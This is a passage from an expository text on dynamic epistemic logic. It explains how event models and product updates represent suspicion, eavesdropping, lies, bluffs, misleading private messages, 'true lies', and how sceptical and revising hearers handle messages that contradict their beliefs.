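| Event | Precondition | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
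|---|---|---|---|
| *suspected message* | p | *message* | *suspected message* and *false alarm* |
| *false alarm* | ⊤ | *skip* | *suspected message* and *false alarm* |
| *message* | p | *message* | *skip* |
| *skip* | ⊤ | *skip* | *skip* |

The designated event is *suspected message*, which Bob can't tell from *false alarm*. Ann believes that an ordinary private message is being sent, so the model has to contain the entire earlier model of a private message to represent her beliefs.

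The coin model now has six worlds, one for each event with precondition p and two for each event with precondition ⊤. At the actual world, Bob reasonably considers it possible that Ann knows p and possible that she doesn't. The recipient of the message is now the one who is mistaken, since Ann knows p but wrongly believes that Bob still takes her to be ignorant. For the children, the same calculation gives 5 + 7 + 5 + 7 = 24 worlds in the whispering scenario.

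Designating *false alarm* instead, with no other change, gives a model of groundless suspicion. Nobody has said anything, and Bob wonders all the same.

The language has no formula for "Bob suspects that someone sent a message". It can express only the effects of the suspicion, such as that Bob considers it possible that Ann knows p. Baltag and colleagues introduce a separate language, whose formulas are about event models, to describe the suspicion directly.

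If Ann can see that Bob is suspicious, a simpler model with only the events *message* and *skip* is enough. Ann's only arrows are a loop at each event, and Bob has all four possible arrows. This is the same model that resulted from forcing Bob's arrows to form an equivalence relation, and nobody in it is deceived.

Open suspicion can still require more events when the outsider doesn't know which message to suspect. In another scenario, C wakes to find A and B apparently confessing, and they see that she has noticed. If A were the only dirty child, A would already have known it and said so, and the same goes for B. The event model therefore needs three announcements (only A knows, only B knows, neither knows) and one event for silence. A and B can tell all four events apart, but C can't distinguish any of them. Each of the seven opening worlds permits silence and exactly one of the announcements,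 which gives the fourteen worlds that Baltag and colleagues arrive at. Their table of events has a fifth row, but it repeats the announcement that neither knows.

Suspecting a private message can help an agent reason correctly. Baltag turns the muddy children puzzle into a game in which a correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses ten. Children a, b and c are muddy and d is clean. After the first round, a and b secretly signal to each other that they are dirty, and in the second round both announce that they know. Child c, who does not consider cheating possible, reasons that a and b could have known so soon only if they were the only muddy children. She declares herself clean and loses. If d suspects the signals, d can infer from c's mistake that c sees a clean face on d, and so answers correctly in the fourth round. Without the suspicion, d cannot make sense of the other answers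 and ends up with inconsistent beliefs.

Baltag also considers an outsider who secretly listens in. In the simplest version, Ann and Bob share p in what they take to be complete privacy while Carol overhears them. The model for this adds a designated event, *overheard*, with precondition p, to the private group message. Carol has a loop at *overheard*, while Ann's and Bob's arrows lead from it to *message*, from which Carol's arrow leads to *skip*. Carol then knows p and knows that the others think she doesn't.

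### Hearing the question but not the answer

In the model of the father's telephone call about the parcel, every agent could tell the three possible answers apart. Bolander points out that this is acceptable only if the two people on the line are the only agents. An employee at the second post office would not learn of the call, and might not even consider it possible that it had happened.

Making the call private takes one more event, *skip*, and new arrows for everyone who is not on the line. Bolander then adds bystanders who are in the room with the caller and hear the question, but cannot hear the voice at the other end. From each of the three answers, the arrows are:

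- for the father and the employee he calls, a loop;
- for a bystander, arrows to all three answers and none to *skip*;
- for everyone else, a single arrow to *skip*.

Everyone has a loop at *skip*. Suppose everyone knows that the employee knows whether the parcel is at her office. Then "I don't know" cannot occur, and each of the other two answers is possible at one of the two original worlds. *Skip* is possible at both, so the product has four worlds. The father learns where the parcel is. A bystander who did not know where it was learns that the father now knows, but not what he knows, as Bob did when Ann looked under the cup in front of him. The employee at the second office still believes that the father does not know where the parcel is.

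The arrows also imply that the employee on the line knows someone beside the father is listening, a detail the story may have left out. At each answer, the employee's only arrow is a loop, while the bystander's arrows lead to all three answers. If the employee doesn't know about the listener, the modeller needs further events to represent the call as she imagines it.

Besides learning that a question has been answered, bystanders sometimes learn something about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who watches a friend become elated during a telephone call. She can't tell what the friend is hearing, but the news is good in every event she still considers possible, so she comes to believe that it is good.

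Who notices an event can depend on the circumstances. The father wants to wrap the present without his daughter finding out that he has it, and whether she notices depends on where she is. In an ordinary event model, the modeller would have to split the wrapping into several events, one for each combination of people present, as with Bob and his glasses. Bolander instead puts a condition on each agent's arrow, so that it leads from the wrapping to *skip* if that agent is somewhere else. When the daughter is at home, a planner can then compute that the father has to wrap the present at the post office.

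## Lies and misleading messages

A coin shows tails, and someone tells Ann and Bob, "It's heads." An event can occur only where its precondition is true, so an announcement with precondition p ("the coin shows heads") cannot occur here. Event models therefore represent the lie with two events. The event that occurs is a false announcement with precondition ¬p, but Ann and Bob take it to be a true announcement with precondition p. Baltag distinguishes the two by giving every action both a precondition and an "appearance" to each agent. The real action need not be among those that a deceived agent considers possible.

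### A false announcement in two events

Van Ditmarsch (2013), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, represents true and false public announcements of φ with a single event model:

| Event | Precondition | Everyone's only arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| *truth* | φ | *truth* |
| *lie* | ¬φ | *truth* |

For the coin, φ is p. *Truth* can occur only at w and *lie* only at v, so the product with the opening model has two worlds:

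| World | Coin | Both players' arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| (w,*truth*) | heads | (w,*truth*) |
| (v,*lie*), actual | tails | (w,*truth*) |

Ann and Bob both believe p, although p is false at the actual world. Every chain of one or more arrows ends at (w,*truth*), so p is common belief between them. Neither considers the actual world possible any more.

If the coin had shown heads, the modeller would have designated *truth*, and the product would have had the same worlds and arrows. The designated event alone determines whether the announcement was true or a lie. Exactly one of the two preconditions holds in every case, so the state of the coin determines which event the modeller must designate.

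The Action-Knowledge Axiom shows why Bob believes the lie. Everyone's only arrow from *lie* leads to *truth*, so [E,*lie*]B_b ψ is equivalent to ¬φ → B_b [E,*truth*]ψ. After the lie, Bob therefore believes whatever he expected to hold after a true announcement. If φ and ψ are both p, the right-hand side is always true, because *truth* can occur only where p is true. Bob therefore always ends up believing p, but if he was already sure of tails, he also ends up believing everything else.

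The speaker is not an agent in this model. Van Ditmarsch compares true announcements to the revelations of a benevolent god and false ones to the words of the devil. Because such a speaker knows all the facts, lying is the same as saying something false.

### Cutting arrows instead of deleting worlds

A shorter way to compute the same result is to keep every world and delete each agent's arrows to worlds where φ is false. This is the simpler, later form of Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's rule, and van Ditmarsch calls it a believed public announcement. In the coin model, the rule deletes both players' arrows to v and keeps their arrows to w, which gives the two-world model above.

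The two methods always give the same result. Each world satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so it appears in the product exactly once. An arrow in the product requires a matching arrow in the event model, and every arrow there leads to *truth*, so only arrows to worlds where φ was true survive.

If φ is true, cutting arrows has the same effect as Plaza's rule of deleting worlds. If the coin shows heads, for example, the arrow-cutting rule leaves the tails world in the model, but no arrow leads there from the actual world, so it does not affect the truth of any formula at the actual world. If φ is false, Plaza's rule would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch points out that no other rule for deleting worlds could represent the lie either. If the arrows form equivalence relations, they still do after any deletion, so every remaining world has an arrow to itself, but a believed lie requires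 that the actual world have no such arrow.

If [φ] stands for a believed announcement, then [φ]B_a ψ is equivalent to B_a(φ → [φ]ψ). Unlike the earlier axioms, this one does not begin with "if the precondition is true", because a believed announcement can happen in any world, whether or not φ is true there. Designating both *truth* and *lie* in the event model gives a believed announcement.

### When Ann is the speaker

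Suppose Ann has looked at the coin while Bob watched, as in the first example, and it shows tails. She tells him, "It's heads."

When a speaker is sincere, the modeller can treat her statement as an outsider's announcement that she believes it. This does not work for a lie. If an outsider falsely announces B_a p, the update removes every arrow to v, where B_a p is false. Ann's only arrow from v led back to v, so she has none left and comes to believe everything, including her own lie.

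Van Ditmarsch therefore gives the speaker and the hearer different arrows. His model has three events, which differ in what Ann believes when she says φ:

| Event | Precondition | Ann's only arrow leads to | Bob's only arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *honest* | B_a φ | *honest* | *honest* |
| *lying* | B_a ¬φ | *lying* | *honest* |
| *bluffing* | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | *bluffing* | *honest* |

Ann knows which of the three she is doing. Bob always takes her to be honest.

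After looking at the coin, Ann believes p at w and ¬p at v, so the product contains the worlds (w,*honest*) and (v,*lying*), and (v,*lying*) is the actual one. From there, Ann's arrow loops back and Bob's leads to (w,*honest*). Ann still knows that the coin shows tails, and she knows that Bob believes her lie. Bob believes that the coin shows heads, that Ann believes so too, and that this is common belief between them.

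As a precondition for lying successfully, van Ditmarsch suggests that Ann believes φ is false, that Bob considers φ possible, and that the two commonly believe that Ann knows whether φ and Bob does not. All of this holds once Bob has watched Ann look. He doesn't include the extra conditions in the definition of lying, because a speaker can lie without knowing whether they hold.

Strictly, Bob learns only that Ann believed φ. As with a sincere speaker, whether he comes to believe φ himself depends on whether he trusts her not to be mistaken.

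A bluff needs a situation in which Ann may not have looked. Suppose Bob turned away for a moment, and for all he knows she either peeked or didn't. In fact she didn't, and the coin shows tails. If she now says "It's heads", the four worlds of this model each permit one event:

| World | Event | Ann's arrows afterwards lead to | Bob's arrow afterwards leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: heads, Ann peeked | *honest* | 1 | 1 |
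| 2: tails, Ann peeked | *lying* | 2 | 1 |
| 3: heads, Ann didn't peek | *bluffing* | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 4: tails, Ann didn't peek (actual) | *bluffing* | 3 and 4 | 1 |

Bob believes that the coin shows heads and that Ann has seen it. Ann still does not know which side the coin shows, but she knows what Bob now believes.

Bluffing could also be defined more broadly, as saying something one doesn't believe, so that every lie would be a bluff. Van Ditmarsch keeps lying and bluffing separate because people usually consider it worse to say what they believe to be false than to say what they merely don't believe. The all-knowing outsider can't bluff, because if he were an agent in the model, with only a loop at each world, he would believe exactly what is true there, and the precondition of *bluffing* would be a contradiction.

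The distinction between lying and bluffing becomes awkward when Ann talks about her own beliefs. If she is unsure how the coin landed and says "It's heads", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe it's heads", she is lying, because an introspective agent who is unsure knows that she doesn't believe it. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both statements bluffs. He proves that one can rewrite every announcement in a normal form that removes the outer "I believe", and he applies the three preconditions to that form.

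Only Bob's arrows represent his trust in Ann. If he had arrows from every event to all three events, he would allow for honesty, lies and bluffs, and would learn nothing from what Ann says. Each world satisfies exactly one of the three preconditions, so the update would keep one copy of each world and all of Bob's arrows between them.

### A misleading private message

Bob can also be deceived by something that nobody says to him. The coin shows heads, and someone secretly tells Ann so, while Bob is led to think that she has secretly been told it shows tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misleading private announcement and represents it with three events:

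| Event | Precondition | Ann's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *real*, designated | p | *real* | *decoy* |
| *decoy* | ¬p | *decoy* | *skip* |
| *skip* | ⊤ | *skip* | *skip* |

Without *real*, this would be an ordinary fully private announcement of ¬p to Ann. The model includes *decoy* and *skip* only to represent what Bob imagines.

*Real* can occur at w, *decoy* at v, and *skip* at both, so the product with the opening model has four worlds:

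| World | Coin | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w,*real*), actual | heads | itself | (v,*decoy*) |
| (v,*decoy*) | tails | itself | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |
| (w,*skip*) | heads | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |
| (v,*skip*) | tails | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |

Bob's only arrow from the actual world leads to (v,*decoy*), so he believes whatever is true there. He is wrong on every level:

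| Subject | What Bob believes | What is the case |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | It shows tails | It shows heads |
| Ann | She believes it shows tails | She knows it shows heads |
| What Ann thinks of him | She thinks he has noticed nothing and still doesn't know how the coin landed | She knows he believes it shows tails |

The encyclopedia lists the same three errors, but its model contains a fourth, Bob's false belief about his own beliefs, which the story does not require. At (v,*decoy*), Bob's arrows lead to a heads world and a tails world, so there he has no opinion about the coin. At the actual world he therefore believes ¬p and also believes that he doesn't believe ¬p.

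This happens because Bob's arrows run from *real* to *decoy* and from *decoy* to *skip*, but not from *real* to *skip*. He also has no loop at *decoy*. His arrows are therefore neither transitive nor Euclidean, so the closure theorem does not guarantee that he stays introspective. In the story, Bob thinks he has found out about a secret message, but the model represents him at *decoy* as having noticed nothing.

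We can fix this by adding an event *discovered* with precondition ¬p, following Baltag's pattern for the eavesdropper. Bob's arrow from *real* now leads to *discovered*, where he has a loop, and Ann's arrow from *discovered* leads to *decoy*. The product has five worlds. Bob still makes the three mistakes in the table, but he now believes that he believes ¬p.

### Lies that come true

Truthfully announcing the Moore sentence "It's heads and Ann doesn't know it" makes it false. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies the opposite case, in which a sentence is false when someone announces it and true afterwards.

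One of their examples is p ∨ B_b p, "The coin shows heads or Bob believes it does." Suppose the coin shows tails and Bob has no idea how it landed. Both halves are false, so the sentence is false. The sentence is true at w, where the coin shows heads, and false at v, where it shows tails. If Bob believes the announcement, it therefore removes his arrows to v and leaves only his arrow to w. He now believes p, so the second half is true and the lie has become true, although the coin still shows tails.

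This happens wherever p ∨ B_b p is false, as long as Bob is introspective. If he doesn't believe p, he doesn't believe it at any world he considers possible. At those worlds, p ∨ B_b p is true only where p is true, so his remaining arrows all lead to worlds where p is true.

Ågotnes and colleagues classify sentences by their truth values before and after a believed announcement:

| Before | True afterwards | False afterwards |
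|---|---|---|
| True | Successful, such as p | Self-refuting, such as p ∧ ¬B_b p |
| False | True lie, such as p ∨ B_b p | Impossible lie, such as p |

The basic statement p appears twice because no announcement turns the coin over.

Some true lies come true only by making the hearer's beliefs inconsistent. If Bob doesn't believe p, announcing B_b p removes all his arrows, because an introspective Bob considers no world possible where he believes p. He then believes everything, including p, so B_b p becomes true. Ågotnes and his coauthors are more interested in believable true lies, where the hearer considers the sentence possible beforehand. If Bob considers p possible, p ∨ B_b p is one of these, and his beliefs remain consistent.

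Introspection is essential here. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the arrows, the only true lies, meaning sentences that always turn from false to true when announced, are trivial ones that are never false. If an agent has no arrows from a world, the announcement removes none, so a sentence that is false there stays false. A true lie must therefore be true at all such worlds. The announcement then removes no arrows to them, so the sentence must also be true at worlds whose arrows all lead to them, and the argument repeats.

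With postconditions, a lie can also come true by changing the facts. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Yingtai and Shanbo are secretly in love, and each will go to Mei's party only if they believe the other is going. Neither plans to go. Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming.

Each private lie needs three events. When Mei falsely tells Yingtai that Shanbo is going, the events are *lie*, which can occur where Shanbo isn't going, *truth*, which can occur where he is, and *skip*. Yingtai's arrow from *lie* leads to *truth*, while Shanbo's arrows from *lie* and *truth* lead to *skip*. After Mei has lied to both, each falsely believes that the other is going. Two further private events then let them change their minds. Yingtai's event has a postcondition that sets "Yingtai is going" to the truth value of "Yingtai believes Shanbo is going",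 and Shanbo's has the same postcondition with the names swapped. Both are now going, so what Mei told them has become true, and Yingtai and Shanbo each expect the other to be surprised.

### The intention to deceive

Philosophers usually require more of a liar than disbelieving what they say. Van Ditmarsch quotes Augustine, who holds that a liar has one thing in mind, says another, and desires to deceive. The precondition B_a ¬φ represents the mismatch between what the liar thinks and says. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out the desire to deceive, and Ågotnes and colleagues note that modal logics whose only operators are for belief don't model intention.

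The omission makes "lying" a broad category. In the Grimm fairytale behind van Ditmarsch's title, a crab chases a hare and a cow has climbed onto a roof. Someone who tells the tale believes that none of this happened, so the precondition for lying is true even if the teller doesn't expect to be believed.

A modeller can partly capture the intention to deceive by representing what the speaker expects. Ann's lie that p convinces Bob if he believes B_a p → p, meaning he trusts her not to be mistaken. Adding B_a B_b(B_a p → p) to the precondition of *lying* therefore restricts it to lies that Ann expects to work. But she can expect an effect without wanting it, and no belief formula expresses the difference. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's logic of lying includes intentions but has no operator for the act of lying. Van Ditmarsch finds this strange because announcements can change the truth of what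 they announce.

Event models don't represent who acts. As van Ditmarsch acknowledges, nothing in the three-event model therefore distinguishes Ann's lie to Bob from an event that nobody brings about and that she and Bob observe differently. One advantage is that a lie in the model doesn't require words. Unlike some philosophers, van Ditmarsch holds that an omission can be a lie, because a muddy child who knows they are muddy but doesn't step forward deceives everyone who knows the rules.

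### Lies and honest mistakes

With Ann in the model, an event model can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Honesty depends on what she believes and truth depends on the coin, so when she says "It's heads" there are four cases besides bluffing:

| Coin | Ann believes heads (*honest*) | Ann believes tails (*lying*) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Honest and true | A lie that happens to be true |
| Tails | An honest mistake | A lie that is false |

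The two-event model cannot make this distinction, because its event *lie* covers every false announcement. "False announcement" would be a better name for it.

Van Ditmarsch argues that a hearer who has only beliefs cannot reliably tell whether a speaker is lying or mistaken, since the hearer may be wrong both about the facts and about what the speaker thinks. The hearer can still have an opinion. Suppose Ann tells Bob that p. Bob takes her to be mistaken if he believes ¬p ∧ B_a p (p is false, but Ann believes it), and to be lying if he believes B_a ¬p (Ann believes p is false). To know which it is, he needs some common knowledge to reason from, such as the rules of a game.

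Van Ditmarsch shows this with a riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a natural number whispered, and it is common knowledge that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. In one version of the conversation, Bill lies:

1. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. So she doesn't have 0, because then she would know that he has 1.
2. Bill says that he knows her number. This is a lie, because she could have 2 or 4. Anne thinks he has 1 or 3. With 1 he would know her number, since she has just ruled out 0, so she concludes that he has 1.
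3. Anne says that she now knows his number. She believes this, but she is mistaken.
4. Bill works out that she has 2. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5, and with neither could he have known her number, so she would have caught him lying.

Bill knows that Anne's last statement was a mistake, not a lie. His own lie has also come true, since he now knows her number.

The last step assumes that if Anne had 4, she would have protested instead of making her statement. The update rule does not guarantee this. If she had 4, Bill's lie would have removed all her arrows. She would then have believed everything, including that she knew his number, and could have made the same statement.

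In another version, Anne lies at the start by saying that she knows Bill's number. She might succeed, because if Bill had 1 he would believe her and conclude that she had 0. But he has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4 and could not have worked out his number from either. He replies, "That's a lie." The three-event model cannot represent him as drawing this conclusion while keeping his beliefs consistent. His only arrow from *lying* leads to *honest*, which cannot occur at any world he considers possible, so he loses all his arrows.

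## Messages that contradict what the hearer believes

Bill lost all his arrows because Anne told him something he could tell was a lie. A true message also removes all of the hearer's arrows if the hearer wrongly believes it is false. Suppose the coin shows heads but Bob is convinced that it shows tails, so his only arrows lead from w to v and from v to v. Ann has no opinion, so she has all four arrows. Someone who has seen the coin then tells them both, "It's heads."

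### How Bob loses his arrows

This is an ordinary public announcement, with one event e that has precondition p and a loop for each player. For Bob, the update goes wrong as follows:

1. The precondition p is true at w and false at v, so (w,e) is the only world in the product.
2. Bob's only arrow from w leads to v, and the pair (v,e) does not exist.
3. Bob therefore has no arrow from (w,e).
4. With no world left to check, B_b φ is true for every φ, including p, ¬p and p ∧ ¬p.

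Ann had an arrow from w to itself, so she simply comes to believe p.

The Action-Knowledge Axiom gives the same result. The formula [E,e]B_b ⊥ is equivalent to p → B_b [E,e]⊥, and [E,e]⊥ is equivalent to ¬p. So if p is true, announcing it leaves Bob believing a contradiction exactly when he already believed ¬p.

Cutting arrows instead of deleting worlds doesn't help, because Bob's only arrow from w leads to a world where p is false, and cutting it leaves him with none. No later product update can give him arrows back. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a woman who believes she locked her office. Someone she trusts then tells her the door was open. A real person would change her mind about the door, but in the model she starts believing everything.

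### The condition that keeps arrows serial

The closure theorem doesn't cover seriality, which requires that there be a world for the arrow to reach. The product is serial exactly when the following formula is true at every world of M, for every event f and every agent a:

pre(f) → ¬B_a ¬(pre(g₁) ∨ … ∨ pre(gₙ)),

where g₁, …, gₙ are the events that a's arrows reach from f. In words, wherever an event can occur, each agent must consider it possible that at least one of the events she would then take to be occurring can occur. For the announcement to Bob, the formula is p → ¬B_b ¬p, which is false at w.

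Aucher's *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* (2008; BMS stands for Baltag, Moss and Solecki) gives conditions for beliefs to stay consistent, both in the whole product and in the part reachable from a given world. The difference matters if Ann is convinced that her throws always come up heads. If she looks under the cup and sees tails, she loses all her arrows and so believes everything. If she sees heads, her beliefs stay consistent, but the product still contains the world (v,*tails*), where she has no arrows. When Ann is the only agent, this world is unreachable from (w,*heads*), so it doesn't affect her beliefs there. When an undecided Bob is watching, his arrows do reach it, so he considers it possible that Ann now believes everything.

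Aucher calls a formula crazy if publicly announcing it makes at least one agent's beliefs inconsistent. An example is p ∧ B_b ¬p, "It's heads, and Bob believes it's tails." In any world where this is true, Bob's arrows lead only to worlds where p is false, and the announcement removes all those arrows. Belardinelli and Zhang add a third clause, "and his beliefs are consistent". If anyone truthfully announces the longer sentence, Bob's beliefs become inconsistent. He then believes everything, including that sentence, which is now false because its third clause is false.

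### Announcing only what everyone can believe

One remedy is to allow an announcement only where the hearers consider its content possible. The announcement to Bob then can't take place. This is a serious limitation, since people often hear things they had ruled out, and those who are mistaken have the most to learn from a true message.

With several hearers, each must consider p possible throughout the part of the model that the agents' arrows reach, not just at the actual world. Suppose Ann and Bob are both undecided about p, but Bob wrongly thinks that Ann is sure that p is false. If someone announces p, Bob keeps an arrow to a world where p is true, but Ann has no arrows from that world, so Bob believes that Ann believes everything. Adding "and Ann considers p possible" to the precondition makes things worse. Bob also learns the precondition, which contradicts what he believes about Ann,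 so he loses his own arrows.

### A sceptical hearer

Bob could instead ignore any message that he can't believe. Van Ditmarsch calls such a hearer sceptical and credits the idea to David Steiner and to Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne. For a single hearer, a public announcement of φ has three events:

| Event | Precondition | Bob's only arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| *true* | φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | *true* |
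| *false* | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | *true* |
| *rejected* | B_b ¬φ | *rejected* |

The upper two events are the true and false announcements from the model of lying, now limited to cases where Bob considers φ possible. If he considers φ impossible, the event *rejected* occurs, whether or not φ is true.

In the example, Bob believes ¬p at both w and v, so only *rejected* can occur. The product is a copy of the old model, and Bob still believes that the coin shows tails. Introspection guarantees that he always has at least one arrow in the product. If he rejects φ, he also rejects it at every world he considers possible, and if he considers φ possible, he has an arrow to a world where φ is true and where he still considers it possible.

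When Ann also hears the announcement, the model needs seven events. There are eight combinations of whether φ is true, whether Ann rejects it and whether Bob rejects it, but the two in which both reject it can be merged. For the undecided Ann and the convinced Bob, the product again has two worlds. Ann's arrows now lead only to the heads world and Bob's only to the tails world. Bob hasn't changed his mind about the coin, but he used to believe that Ann was undecided and now believes that she has believed a false announcement.

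If Ann is the speaker, van Ditmarsch uses six events, because she may be honest, lying or bluffing, and in each case Bob may or may not find her statement believable. Ann doesn't learn from the event whether Bob believes her. This corrects the model of the number riddle in which Anne has 2, Bill has 3, and Anne opens by lying that she knows his number. Bill rejects the lie and still considers it possible that she has 2 or 4. Informally, he has a reason to favour 2, since with 4 she would have known that he couldn't believe her. The update doesn't include this inference, because the model doesn't represent why anyone would tell a lie they know won't be believed.

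The drawback of scepticism is that nobody can correct Bob's false beliefs. If he is undecided and someone falsely tells him that the coin shows tails, he accepts the lie and afterwards rejects every truthful report of heads.

### A hearer who revises his beliefs

According to what Belardinelli and Zhang call the standard diagnosis, the trouble comes from treating whatever an agent disbelieves as something she has ruled out. Most people believe they are not dreaming, but they regard a dream as implausible, not impossible. Plausibility models represent this difference. In van Ditmarsch's version, which follows work by Baltag and Sonja Smets, an equivalence relation groups the worlds an agent can't tell apart into cells, and she ranks the worlds in each cell by plausibility. At a given world, she knows what is true throughout its cell and believes what is true at the cell's most plausible worlds.

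Events have a ranking too. In the product, a pair (u,f) is more plausible than a pair (t,g) if

- f is more plausible than g, or
- f and g are equally plausible and u is more plausible than t.

The ranking of the events therefore takes priority, and the old ranking of the worlds only breaks ties.

Bob now has w and v in the same cell, with v more plausible, so he believes, but does not know, that the coin shows tails. The announcement has two events, *truth* with precondition p and *lie* with precondition ¬p, and Bob can't rule out either. The product therefore keeps both worlds, as (w,*truth*) and (v,*lie*). Because Bob finds *truth* more plausible than *lie*, (w,*truth*) becomes the more plausible world, and he now believes that the coin shows heads.

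The same event model also works if Bob has seen that the coin shows tails. His cell then contains only v, where *lie* is the only event that can occur. Afterwards he still knows that the coin shows tails and also knows that the announcement was false. When Ann is the speaker, van Ditmarsch has Bob consider honesty more plausible than bluffing, and bluffing more plausible than lying, so he suspects a lie only when he can exclude the other two.

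The drawback is that the latest message always wins. Van Ditmarsch describes the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him every time. The three kinds of hearer respond differently to such a speaker. Suppose Bob is undecided and hears three announcements about the coin in turn:

| Bob hears | Ordinary update | Sceptical | Revising |
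|---|---|---|---|
| "It's tails" | believes tails | believes tails | believes tails |
| "It's heads" | believes everything | believes tails | believes heads |
| "It's tails" | believes everything | believes tails | believes tails |

None of the three hearers considers how reliable the speaker is or how often they have heard a claim. Van Ditmarsch lists the lack of degrees of confidence as a limitation of his logics. Revision also complicates the axioms, because what Bob will believe after an announcement depends on what he would believe on the assumption that it is true. The language therefore needs an operator for conditional belief.

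### Building an event model from the desired belief

Schlögl and colleagues keep ordinary arrows. They start from the beliefs that a private communication should produce and construct an event model that produces them, avoiding inconsistency where possible.

In one example, three brothers are preparing for an exam, and it is common belief that none of them knows the answer to a certain question. Loki convinces Balder that Thor and Loki have both settled on an answer. A private message with the precondition "Thor believes p" would leave Balder with no arrows, because Thor does not believe p in any world Balder considers possible.

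The coin allows a smaller version. In the opening model, where neither player has looked, the goal is B_b B_a p, "Bob believes that Ann believes the coin shows heads." Bob himself should stay undecided, and Ann should notice nothing. No world in the model satisfies B_a p, so it can't serve as the precondition of the event that Bob takes to be occurring. The constructed model instead gives the Ann whom Bob imagines new arrows:

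| Event | Precondition | Ann's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *actual*, designated | ⊤ | *skip* | *picture* |
| *picture* | ⊤ | *convinced* | *picture* |
| *convinced* | p | *convinced* | *skip* |
| *skip* | ⊤ | *skip* | *skip* |

The event *picture* can occur at both w and v, so Bob remains undecided about the coin. From either resulting world, Ann's arrow leads to (w,*convinced*), so Bob believes that she believes p. From the actual world, Ann's arrows lead to an unchanged copy of the initial model.

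The general procedure builds such a model from the inside of the goal outwards:

- For B_i ξ, where ξ is about the facts only, add an event with precondition ξ. Agent i's arrow leads there from *actual*, and i has a loop there. Everyone else's arrows from both events lead to *skip*.
- For B_i(ξ ∧ ψ), where ψ is a goal about the beliefs of others, build the model for ψ first. Then add an event for i with precondition ξ, or ⊤ if the goal has no factual part. The other agents' arrows from this event go where they went from *actual* in the model for ψ. Agent i's arrow from *actual* now leads to the new event, and everyone else's leads to *skip*.
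- For two goals that concern different agents, build both models and merge their *actual* events and their *skip* events.

Schlögl and colleagues prove that the goal is always true after the update and that agents whose beliefs the goal doesn't mention keep all their beliefs. They also show that if the goal requires Bob to believe a factual statement ξ, his beliefs become inconsistent exactly when he considered ξ impossible. The method therefore doesn't keep Bob's beliefs consistent when he is sure of tails and hears "heads". In that case it constructs a private message with precondition p, and Bob again loses his arrows.

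The same limit applies to beliefs about beliefs. If Bob had been certain that Ann believed tails, the model in the table would keep his own beliefs consistent but make him believe that Ann's were inconsistent.

### The pointed update

Schlögl and colleagues combine the constructed event model with a Kripke model using their pointed update, which builds only the reachable part of the product. It starts with the designated pair and keeps adding pairs that some agent's arrows reach from a pair already included, until there are none left to add.

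For the goal about Ann, the product update produces seven worlds. The pointed update produces six, because no arrow leads to the copy of *actual* at the world that is not the real one. A second product update with the same event model gives 25 worlds, while a second pointed update still gives six. Schlögl and colleagues prove that repeating a pointed update with one of the models they construct never changes the result.

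The pointed update can't restore arrows that the product update would remove, but it discards unreachable worlds where an agent's beliefs are inconsistent. The relevant condition for this update is Aucher's condition on the reachable part of the product.

Schlögl and colleagues permit only goals that add beliefs. They exclude goals such as "Bob no longer believes it's tails", because new ignorance may conflict with what Bob already believes. They also exclude "Bob believes p or Bob believes q", because it can be achieved in more than one way.

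### Making an agent give up a belief

Product update with a purely informational event can add factual beliefs but can never remove one. If Bob has an arrow from (u,f) to (t,g) in the product, he already had one from u to t, and the event leaves the facts at t unchanged. So if he believed ¬p before the event, p is false at every world he considers possible afterwards.

If someone tells the convinced Bob, "It might be heads," the sensible response is to suspend judgment. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility models can't represent this either, at least when they start with just the two worlds, v more plausible than w. To be undecided, Bob must have a heads pair and a tails pair tied as most plausible. Under the priority rule, two pairs tie only if both their events and their worlds tie, and w and v are not tied.

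Their solution is an operation that adds arrows. Contracting on φ, which represents the public announcement that φ might be false, changes each agent's arrows from each world u as follows:

- If she believes φ at u, she keeps her arrows and gains one to every world where φ is false.
- If she doesn't believe φ at u, her arrows from u stay the same.

"It might be heads" contracts on ¬p. Bob believes ¬p at both worlds, so he gains an arrow to w from each. He now has all four arrows and is undecided. Ann already considered heads possible, so her arrows don't change. Adding arrows for her too could make her lose unrelated beliefs for no reason.

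With [÷φ]ψ for "ψ is true after contracting on φ", and ∀ψ for "ψ is true at every world of the model", the axiom for belief is:

[÷φ]B_a ψ is equivalent to B_a [÷φ]ψ ∧ (B_a φ → ∀(¬φ → [÷φ]ψ)).

An agent who believed φ must therefore check ψ at every world where φ is false, as well as at the worlds she already considered possible. The operation can add only worlds that are still in the model. If an earlier announcement of tails deleted every heads world, the message "it might be heads" has no effect.

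To cover private and semi-private messages too, Belardinelli and Zhang extend event models with a second set of arrows, written Q⁺. An agent has an arrow from (u,f) to (t,g) in the new product if she has ordinary arrows from u to t and from f to g, or if she has a Q⁺ arrow from f to g, whatever her earlier beliefs. For "it might be heads", the event model needs two events, with preconditions p and ¬p. Bob has all the ordinary arrows between them and a Q⁺ arrow from each to the event with precondition p.

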